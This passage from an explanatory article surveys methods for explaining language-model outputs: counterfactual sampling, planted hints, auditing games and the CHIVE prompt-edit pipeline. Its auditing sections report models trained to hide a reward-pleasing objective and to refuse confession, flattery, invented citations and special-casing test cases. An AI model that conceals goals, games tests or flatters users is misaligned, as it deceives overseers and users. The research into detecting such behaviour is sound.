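| Edited prompt | log 0.3 + 0.50 = −0.70 | log 0.7 + 1.50 = 1.14 | answer |

With this noise, the edit would have removed the refusal. With noise of 1.50 and 0.50 instead, the chatbot would have refused both versions.

Chatzi and colleagues build the rule into the sampler and store the state of the random number generator at each step so they can recreate the noise. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a sea captain who ends up "forever haunted by the what-ifs". When they deleted the word "trusty" from the description of her ship and reused the noise, the story stayed the same until its final words, which became "forever lost at sea". With fresh noise, the story would probably have changed much earlier, and nobody could have told which changes the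 deletion caused.

Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the generated text. The chosen token must have had the highest sum of log probability and noise at its step, so they draw a plausible value for that sum, draw lower sums for all the other tokens, and subtract the log probabilities to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so this gives a range of possible counterfactuals. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses noise recovered this way to control how closely a newly generated text resembles a reference text.

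Ravfogel and colleagues mostly changed the model rather than the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and the edit also altered unrelated details. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian.

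### Beckers's objection

Beckers argues that this method describes neither the program that actually runs nor the language model as people intend it. An actual program generates its random numbers deterministically, perhaps starting from the time on the computer's clock. Taken literally, a counterfactual about that program would depend on irrelevant details. "What if the prompt had been different?" could have a different answer from "What if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday?" Using Gumbel noise avoids this dependence by replacing the program's own sampling procedure. But if people think of a language model as choosing tokens truly at random, there is no hidden noise to hold fixed.

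Beckers therefore uses a nondeterministic causal model, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables that affect it, rather than an equation with a noise term. Observing a run shows only that these causes happened to produce this effect. Each output token depends on the entire prompt, so any edit to the prompt changes the causes of every token. The original run then gives no information about the counterfactual output, and Beckers proves that counterfactual outputs have the same distribution as ordinary outputs for the edited prompt. One can find out what the chatbot might have said by running the edited prompt, even for commercial models whose samplers nobody outside the company can inspect.

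He also points out that Gumbel noise favours outputs close to the original. It satisfies a condition called counterfactual stability, under which another token can replace the chosen one only if the other token's probability has grown by a larger factor. Many explanations consist of a small edit that leads to a very different output, and this bias is unhelpful for finding one.

### Three answers for one refusal

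The two approaches give different chances that the edit would have removed the refusal. Each draw of the noise produces a refusal under both prompts, only the original, only the edited version, or neither. The table shows how 100 draws divide among these four outcomes under three assumptions.

| Refuses | Fresh sampling | Shared Gumbel noise | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 27 | 30 | 20 |
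| Only the original | 63 | 60 | 70 |
| Only the edited version | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Chance that the edit removes a refusal | 63/90 = 0.70 | 60/90 ≈ 0.667 | 70/90 ≈ 0.778 |

In every column, the model refuses the original in 90 draws and the edited version in 30. The final row gives the probability of necessity, which is the number of draws in which the model refuses only the original, divided by the 90 in which it refuses the original.

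Fresh sampling makes the two outputs independent. Of the 90 draws that refuse the original, 70% answer the edited version, which is 63.

With shared Gumbel noise, whether the chatbot refuses a prompt depends only on the gap between the noise for "answer" and the noise for "refuse" (the first minus the second). It refuses the original when the gap is less than log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the edited version when the gap is less than log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. Every draw that makes it refuse the edited version therefore makes it refuse the original too, so the first row has 30 draws and the second has 60.

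Suppose the model refuses the original prompt on 90 of 100 draws and the edited version on 30. These rates alone do not determine the probability of necessity, which is the share of the original's refusals that the edit would have prevented. Let c be the number of draws on which the model refuses only the edited version. Then it refuses both on 30 − c draws and only the original on 60 + c. Since it answers the original on only 10 draws, c must be between 0 and 10, so the probability of necessity must be between 60/90 and 70/90. More samples would make the rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

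The figure of 0.667 depends on treating refusal as a single choice. If the edit also changed the words the chatbot uses to refuse, shared noise could give a higher number, still within the range.

### A reply to Beckers

The case for keeping the noise fixed is clearest when an edit has no effect on the model's probabilities. Suppose deleting a double space from a request leaves every token's probability unchanged, so the chatbot still refuses 90% of the time. Fresh sampling gives a 10% chance that the deletion would have removed the refusal, while shared noise gives 0. Beckers himself considers a model that chooses among the same 1,000 equally likely outputs under either of two prompts. Under fresh sampling, there is a 99.9% chance that switching prompts would have produced a different output. But a rerun would probably give a different output even without the switch, so the switch would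 not be the reason. Fresh sampling therefore conflicts with Lee and colleagues' requirement that a fact score 0 if it could not have affected the outcome.

Beckers can avoid this result by excluding the outputs that counterfactual stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. But in the refusal case, his correction does not fit the known rates. If the model refused the original, the correction excludes nothing, so the chance of refusing the edited version stays at 30%. If the model answered the original, the correction excludes refusal. Averaged over both cases, the edited version's refusal rate comes to 0.9 × 30% = 27%, but the true rate is 30%. Shared noise gives the true rate when averaged in this way. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, hold that any well-defined method must do so.

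The reply also partly answers the charge that Gumbel noise is an arbitrary choice. With only two possible outputs, stability and the two rates together force c to be 0, so any noise that meets both conditions gives 0.667. With three or more outputs, Beckers is right that the choice matters. In one of his examples, the edited prompt makes the original output impossible and gives two others probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60. Gumbel noise changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, and nothing in the original run seems to justify the shift.

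Whether anyone recorded the noise seems more important than either argument. If a developer uses Chatzi and colleagues' sampler and stores the generator's states, the noise is a fact about what happened, and holding it fixed is no stranger than holding any other fact at its actual value. Beckers objects that this requires changing the sampler, but on his preferred interpretation, two samplers with the same probabilities belong to the same language model. If nobody recorded the noise, the Gumbel figure depends on an assumption about a process no one observed, and the rates support only a range of 0.667 to 0.778.

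### Comparing actions instead of tokens

Shared noise can give misleading counterfactuals when the model is an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by writing text. Pona and colleagues imagine an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual replaces the bear with a lion, and option 2 is now to confront the animal, while options 1 and 3 are cautious. Because the agent originally produced the token "2", the shared-noise method raises the probability of "2" in the lion scene. It therefore predicts that the agent would confront the lion, even though the agent hid from the bear.

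Free text complicates counterfactuals because different words can express the same action. For example, a coding agent can delete a folder with many different commands. Each sampling noise value is also tied to a position in the output, so if the counterfactual text gains or loses a word, the later values apply to different parts of the sentence.

Pona and colleagues therefore add a variable for what an action means in its context, such as whether it is cautious. Their method has three steps:

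- From the meaning of the observed action, infer the noise that affects meaning.
- Use that noise to predict the meaning of the action in the new situation.
- Choose among the available actions according to how likely the model is to take each one and how well it fits the predicted meaning.

Suppose the agent in the lion scene would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the second step gives a 90% chance of caution. Options 1 and 3, the cautious ones, share this 90% in the ratio 3 to 2, and option 2 gets the remaining 10%. The counterfactual probabilities are therefore 0.54, 0.10 and 0.36. The calculation requires only samples from the model, not access to its sampler.

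In one experiment, the researchers altered GPT2-XL's internal states to make it write biographies of women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with the token-level one. In another experiment, they changed a word in the opening of a Reddit comment. For GPT2-XL, the most likely emotion of the rest of the comment changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with the token-level one. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 5% and 37%.

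These are small models, and the test scores the method on preserving the feature it was set to preserve, which does not show that its counterfactuals are correct. If the alteration makes the model assign different professions to women, an engineer checking for bias would want to see those changes. Someone also has to choose which meanings to compare, and the method still needs an assumption about the noise behind them, so the dispute with Beckers shifts to the level of meanings and remains unsettled.

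### When behaviour rates are enough

An engineer who wants a chatbot to stop refusing a type of request needs only refusal rates, because future responses will be sampled with new noise. The best edit is the one that lowers the refusal rate most.

Behaviour rates are often sufficient to rank the causes of a single output too. Let p be the behaviour rate under the original prompt and q the rate after an edit. The edit's score is 1 − q under fresh sampling. Under shared noise with two possible outputs, it is 1 − q/p, or 0 if q is higher than p. Both scores rise as q falls below p, so they rank the edits that reduce the behaviour in the same order.

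Fresh sampling and shared noise can rank facts differently when the ranking multiplies these scores by another factor, such as how often each fact is absent. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of the time. Removing fact X lowers the rate to 10%, and X is absent from 10% of prompts. Removing fact Y lowers the rate only to 85%, but Y is absent from 90% of prompts. Fresh sampling gives X a score of 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 and Y a score of 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, so Y ranks first. Shared noise gives them about 0.089 and 0.05, so X ranks first. Shared noise seems to give the better answer here, because most of Y's score under fresh sampling comes from refusals that would have disappeared by chance on resampling, even with Y present.

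How much the choice of method matters also depends on how common the output was:

| Behaviour rate before and after the edit | Fresh sampling | Shared noise | Range the rates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 30, then 1 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 to 1 |
| 90%, then 30% | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.667 to 0.778 |
| 0.1%, then 0.05% | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.1%, then 0.1% | 0.999 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first row shows Gemma's mistake about randomNum, which renaming the parameters would almost certainly have prevented by every method's estimate. For an output that appears once in a thousand samples, fresh sampling gives nearly every edit a score close to 1, including edits that do nothing, because a rerun would almost never repeat the output. If an edit leaves the output rates unchanged, those rates alone are not enough to tell whether it would have prevented this particular output. When an agent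 takes a harmful action that occurs only once in a thousand runs, investigators who have the stored random state can rerun the same draw without the suspected cause. If they don't have the random state, they can say how much the suspected cause raises the risk of such an action, but often not whether it was necessary in this case.

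## Checking explanations against causes known in advance

Nobody knows in advance what caused a real unexpected output. An engineer can rerun prompts and rank possible causes without learning whether the ranking method misses real causes or credits false ones. Researchers therefore also test methods on cases they have built, where they know the cause because they put it there. They can train a network to compute a known formula, add a hint to a prompt, or train an unusual behavior into a model and have someone else look for it.

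Agreement with human judgements can't replace a check against known causes, since people may be satisfied with a false explanation. Building a test case shows which facts made a difference to the output, and often how large the difference was. But whoever writes the answer key still has to choose a criterion, such as responsibility or abnormality, for deciding which of several real causes should come first.

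### Networks that compute a known formula

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) tested explanation tools on small neural networks that compute logical formulas. Each network had 12 true-or-false inputs, and its formula used between 3 and 10 of them. The researchers trained each network until it was always right, so the formula shows which inputs caused each output. The unused inputs act as decoys because changing them has no effect.

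Tritscher and colleagues earlier used a similar test with a yes-or-no answer key. An input counted as relevant if changing it would change the part of the formula it belonged to. In "true and false", only the false input is relevant. This is a but-for test, so it finds no relevant input in "true or true". Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues therefore use the degree of responsibility instead.

We can work out an answer key by hand for one of the refusal rules used earlier. The chatbot refuses if a request contains "execute the parent" (B), or if it contains "kill the child" (A) and no code (C stands for code):

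R = B or (A and not C)

Suppose a request contains both phrases and no code. If each variable appears only once in the formula, as here, two passes are enough.

The first pass works upwards and counts how many inputs would have to change to flip each part of the formula. Changing either A or C would make "A and not C" false, so flipping that part takes one change. Flipping B also takes one. Both sides of the "or" are true, so flipping R takes two.

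The second pass works downwards and counts how many other changes are needed before each input becomes decisive. B becomes decisive once the other side of the "or" is false, which takes one change, so its responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A and C each become decisive once B is false, so they also get 1/2, and the answer key for this request is a three-way tie. Without "execute the parent", A and C would each get 1 and B would get 0. Each combination of inputs therefore needs its own key, and 12 inputs have 4,096 combinations.

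The researchers compared seven tools. B-ReX is their adaptation of ReX, the program that searches images for sufficient sets of pixels. Two others estimate Shapley values, and four use the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when a tool divides the credit among the inputs exactly as the key does. The table gives averages over 10 random formulas of each kind. "With reversals" means the formula could include "not" and "exclusive or", so making an input true can turn the output false.

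| | 3 variables, with reversals | 10 variables, with reversals | 10 variables, only "and" and "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.021 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.075 |
| DeepLift | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.072 |
| Saliency | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| Shapley Values | 0.139 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| KernelShap | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.206 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.319 | 0.342 | 0.487 |

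B-ReX came closest to the key at every size, although its lead over the gradient methods shrank as the formulas with reversals grew.

B-ReX also had an advantage, because the researchers designed it to estimate responsibility, which is what the key contains. Shapley values measure something else. In the refusal example, suppose we replace the three facts with their opposites one at a time, in random order. The refusal disappears when B is replaced unless B comes first, so B gets 2/3 of the credit, and A and C get 1/6 each. These are the correct Shapley values, yet after we scale both sets of scores to add up to 1, their divergence from the three-way tie in the key is 0.06 or 0.08, depending on the base of the logarithm. B-ReX was about as far from the key on the largest formulas.

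The Shapley ranking arguably suits this request better than the key does. To get an answer from the chatbot, a user has to delete "execute the parent", but can then either delete "kill the child" or add code. Part of the gap between B-ReX and the Shapley tools therefore comes from different ways of ordering causes, rather than mistakes in finding them.

A second measure comes closer to testing whether the tools find the right causes. The researchers repeated Tritscher and colleagues' test, which counts how often a tool's top-ranked inputs are exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX succeeded at least 98% of the time on three simple formulas. On a formula that joins two "exclusive or" pairs with "and", it succeeded 64% of the time, behind Saliency at 77% and DeepLift at 73%. On a longer formula with ten variables and reversals, B-ReX was again the best tool but succeeded only 38% of the time, which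 is a reason for caution about its rankings for larger systems.

### Hints planted in the prompt

The easiest cause to plant for a language model is a hint. Researchers add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question. The hint may not affect the answer, so they then remove it and see whether the answer changes.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used hints to train models to reveal in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, what influenced them. Every question had two options, so a changed answer moved either towards the hint or away from it. The training hints changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 35% of general-knowledge questions. The other 65% are useful too, because a good explanation shouldn't name a hint as the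 cause of an answer it didn't change.

During training, a second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the answer would have been without the hint. The training rewards reasoning that leads to correct predictions. When the reasoning leads to a wrong prediction, the original model rewrites it to state the hint's influence and then learns from the rewritten version.

In one example, someone asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it. Adding to the prompt that the user thinks the answer is no changes the model's answer from yes to no. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified the answer by calling the offence minor. After training, the model argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

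Hase and Potts score the simulator with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influential hints detected × share of harmless hints cleared)

A simulator that always predicts that the hint had no effect would be right about 65% of the time here, but its G-mean would be 0. Training raised the G-mean by 35 points on general-knowledge questions. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influential hints detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of harmless hints.

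The same method helped much less with ordinary changes to a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on the sentence problems and not at all on general knowledge. In two of the other three sets of questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because the reasoning became more informative.

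Karvonen and colleagues cite the contrast between 35 points and 2 as evidence that success with hints may overstate how well a method works in general. The two figures are on different scales, so their ratio isn't meaningful, but Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two settings, which supports Karvonen and colleagues' conclusion. The improvement also varied with the type of hint. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% when hints favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% when they argued against one.

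A further experiment suggests why hints are easier. Hase and Potts moved the hint from the first version of the question to the second, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it and could only guess which of several hints to discuss. When the model can see a planted hint, it can learn what sort of fact its explanation needs to mention, whereas an ordinary prompt contains many facts that could have mattered.

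Hint tests therefore check whether an explanation is right about one candidate cause, not whether it ranks several causes correctly by size of effect. Researchers could test ranking by planting two hints in the same prompt and measuring how much each changes the rate of the behaviour.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, the investigator has to come up with the candidate explanations. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a specialised set of examples) until it has a hidden quirk. An investigator who doesn't know the quirk then tries to find it. Researchers score a tool by how much more often investigators succeed with it than without it.

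*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which human teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can label, were among the techniques that helped. The result shows that people can uncover a planted objective, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

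Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can repeat the investigation many times. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 quirks, such as flattering the user or inventing citations about AI safety. For each quirk, they combined two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the quirk, and the run succeeded if another model judged at least one of them correct.

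| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the openings of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a helper model to produce many varied prompts at once. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the quirk from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

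An agent can also miss the right answer when a tool gives it the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Success rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together. The tool that made the model more "honest" hurt the agent's investigations partly because the model admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

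Auditing games test whether an agent finds the correct answer, not how highly the agent ranks it. The agent gets ten guesses, and a run counts the same whether the correct answer comes first or tenth. The answer is also a general tendency, such as flattering users. An investigator could identify that tendency without knowing what triggered it in a particular conversation, which is what an engineer needs to know to explain a single unexpected output.

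### Are planted causes too easy to find?

Critics can object that the planted causes in these tests are simpler, stronger and fewer than natural ones. A hint is one sentence with an obvious purpose, and each model in *AuditBench* has only one planted quirk. A natural output may depend on several ordinary features of a prompt, none of which looks suspicious.

There is good evidence that the way researchers plant a quirk affects the results. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried several tools, including an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

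With the oracle, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when other models learned the same quirks by imitating the first set, although the quirks were about as strong. It was 10.8% for models that learned the quirk as part of a normal stage of training, which is probably the most realistic method. A tool tested on one kind of planted quirk could therefore seem much more effective than it is.

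Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. If a model has been fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, an investigator can find the word by looking for concepts that are absent from the prompt. This doesn't work for Gemma's mistake about randomNum, because the names max and min are already in the prompt and the hard part is connecting them to the error. The same kinds of tools did not help predict naturally occurring behaviour.

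Planted quirks can also make tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that installing a quirk often damages the rest of the model. In one comparison, two models showed a quirk equally often, but one of them repeated itself when given ordinary questions. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

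The main reply to the critics is that only a planted cause provides an answer nobody disputes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers most need interpretability tools for questions they can't check, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so. If a tool fails when the answer is known, there is little reason to trust it on those questions. This argument is persuasive when the planted case is easier than the real one, but weaker when the fine-tuning has damaged the model, since the tool might have worked on an undamaged one.

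Researchers can make the planted cases better. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a fine-tuned model still has its general abilities and still writes like the original. They also mix the two models' weights:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

A lower q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the quirk. The researchers used this method on medical models with planted biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily when the patient is a woman. Each test case has a matching version without the detail that triggers the bias, so they can check that the biased answer depends on that detail. This gives them a known cause for a single output, which an ordinary auditing game doesn't provide.

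Wang and colleagues also retrained models from an earlier collection called Pando, in which each model follows a hidden decision rule, for example about whether to buy a car with certain attributes. An investigator has to recover the rule well enough to predict new decisions. Because researchers know the rule, they could also calculate each attribute's responsibility for a particular decision, as they can for a Boolean formula. They could then use such a model to test both whether an explanation method finds the causes and whether it ranks them correctly, although the ranking would be correct only for people who accept responsibility as the right way to rank causes.

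## Checking an explanation by predicting new outputs

Most of the outputs that engineers want to explain have no known cause to check an explanation against, because nobody planted one. But an explanation implies what the model will output on new prompts, and anyone who can run the model can test that. If Gemma misstated the range of randomNum because of the parameter names, renaming the parameters should remove the mistake, and if the rain animation caused it, deleting the animation should remove it.

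There is a strong case for judging explanations by experiment, because the true causes of a natural output are usually unknown, while the results of an edit can be observed. An experiment can also show that a plausible explanation is wrong. And people don't have to agree on what counts as a cause before running one. Those who disagree about whether a refusal has one cause or two can still agree on what the chatbot will do when both phrases are removed from the prompt.

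### How well a reader can predict the model

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. They acknowledge that the idea is older, but they were the first to apply it to free-text explanations. In their example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it said the opposite.

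Chen and colleagues score explanations in two ways. Precision is the share of new questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer, excluding questions to which the explanation does not apply. Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found an explanation, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing it.

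A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because a reader might have predicted most of the answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore ask a second model to predict each answer twice, with and without the explanation, and calculate

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, for a gain of 0.30. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models make predictions before and after reading an explanation.

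Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Every model's explanations helped the five predictors guess its answers, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. But in 5% to 15% of cases, all five were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

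However, each model answered each question only once, so some of the failures could be due to chance. A model that samples its answers can give one that contradicts a good explanation.

### From an unexpected output to a testable claim

Karvonen and colleagues built their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), to run this kind of test on behaviour that occurs naturally. It has four steps:

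1. Sample 30 responses to each prompt. The main evaluation used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Screen the responses for unexpected behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, flags the behaviour and writes a yes/no question for detecting it.
3. Investigate the behaviour with 5 to 15 prompt edits. After each edit, the target model gives a fresh set of responses, and another model answers the yes/no question for each one.
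4. Judge how well the experiments support the resulting explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation keeps investigations with an average score of at least 8.

The yes/no question never changes after the second step, so the investigator cannot redefine the behaviour to suit a result.

Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments, rather than the explanations, to decide which claims are true, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out claims with changes in between as too ambiguous. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator thought those edits were worth trying.

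Three filters then remove unsuitable claims. The first requires a concrete mechanism, which excludes cases such as a story whose hero changes from Sarah to Anna after any small edit. The second repeats each experiment from a description of the edit, and the third removes edits that changed more than one thing. The last two each keep about 90% of the claims that reach them. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The first filter and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced these to 1,637, and the other two filters reduced them to 1,294.

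### Tools that read activations did not help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three interpretability tools that had worked in auditing games. Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations, sparse autoencoders break activations down into labelled features, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation.

A predictor model read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. With a tool, it could also make up to five queries about the target model's activations. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

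| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the researchers allowed more queries.

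The tools changed the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so its overall accuracy fell by about two points. Most of the changed answers moved towards predicting that the edit would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that the tools describe the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues to the connection were common, but the predictor could usually get the same information from the conversation.

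Some clues misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch but didn't name a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32. But changing the default did stop Gemma from looking up "xqc".

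This is good evidence against using these three tools to predict the effects of prompt edits, but weaker evidence about what activations contain. Activations might contain the connection in a form that current tools miss, or it might be visible only in the network's weights or circuits. Nobody knows how well an ideal predictor could do, since some edits may have unpredictable effects.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

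The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's AUROC on claims from new investigations.

The training also improved predictions about planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it correctly predicted a change for 82% of the opinions whose removal changed the answer, and wrongly predicted one for 9% of the others. The larger model improved much less. It predicted none of the changes before training and 11% afterwards, with no false alarms.

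These improvements don't show that the models were introspecting. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on data about Qwen3-8B, and vice versa, each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage for self-knowledge, since a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. But the tasks in that study were simpler, with a short list of attributes and two possible answers.

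Training the Qwen models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific effects that were often wrong.

### What thirty responses can show

Each of these results depends on behaviour rates, and a rate from 30 responses is only an estimate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating the output of a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful. Thirty runs are much better, but they still leave considerable noise. If the true rates before and after an edit are p and q, the standard error of the measured difference, roughly its typical error, is

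√[p(1 − p)/30 + q(1 − q)/30]

When both rates are near one half, the standard error of their difference is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points. An edit with no effect will then appear to change the rate by 25 points or more about once in 20 tests. The standard error is smaller when the rates are closer to 0% or 100%, and is about 8 points when both are 90%.

The next table shows how CHIVE's two thresholds would classify edits with different true effects.

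| True rates before and after the edit | Claim counts as false | Too ambiguous to use | Claim counts as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 75% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 65% and 35% | 11% | 82% | 7% |
| 75% and 25% | 0.1% | 44% | 56% |

The 50-point threshold is almost four standard errors from zero, so an edit with no effect will hardly ever pass it. The 15-point threshold is only slightly more than one standard error from zero. A "false" verdict is therefore less reliable than a "true" one, because one in nine edits with a real 30-point effect would be labeled "false". Repeating the experiments, as CHIVE's second filter does, should catch many of these mistakes.

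In the randomNum investigation, for example, adding a comment that explained what max and min really do lowered the error rate from 87% to 73%, a difference of about four responses. CHIVE's report lists the comment among the refuted hypotheses. The comment clearly does not fix the mistake, but the sample is too small to distinguish no effect from a modest one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point difference between error rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 170 responses to each version.

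Trying many edits makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 50% of responses, and an engineer tries ten edits that have no effect on it. If the engineer compares each edit with the same 30 original responses and accepts any change of more than 15 percentage points, at least one edit will appear to work about 85% of the time. With the 50-point threshold, this would happen in fewer than one in 700 investigations.

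Using the same original responses throughout can also bias the results. If the behaviour happened to be unusually common in them, every edit will seem to reduce it. The screening step makes this more likely because it selects behaviour that is common in those responses. Running the original prompt again before testing any edits would remove this bias.

Noise matters more in CHIVE's training data, where each rate comes from only 10 responses. When both rates are near one half, the standard error of their difference is about 22 points, and an edit with no effect would pass the 50-point threshold about 4% of the time. Showing that an edit halves the rate of a rare behaviour from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 47,000 responses to each version, which helps explain why CHIVE leaves out behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of samples.

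### Starting from the change and looking for its effects

CHIVE starts with an unexpected output and looks for the cause. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead start with a change to a model, such as further training, and look for unintended effects.

One pipeline groups prompts by topic and gives the same prompts to the original and modified models. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from one group and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another model then reads the hypothesis and an unlabeled response to a new prompt, and scores which of the two models the response fits better according to the hypothesis. If these scores separate the two models reliably enough, the hypothesis passes.

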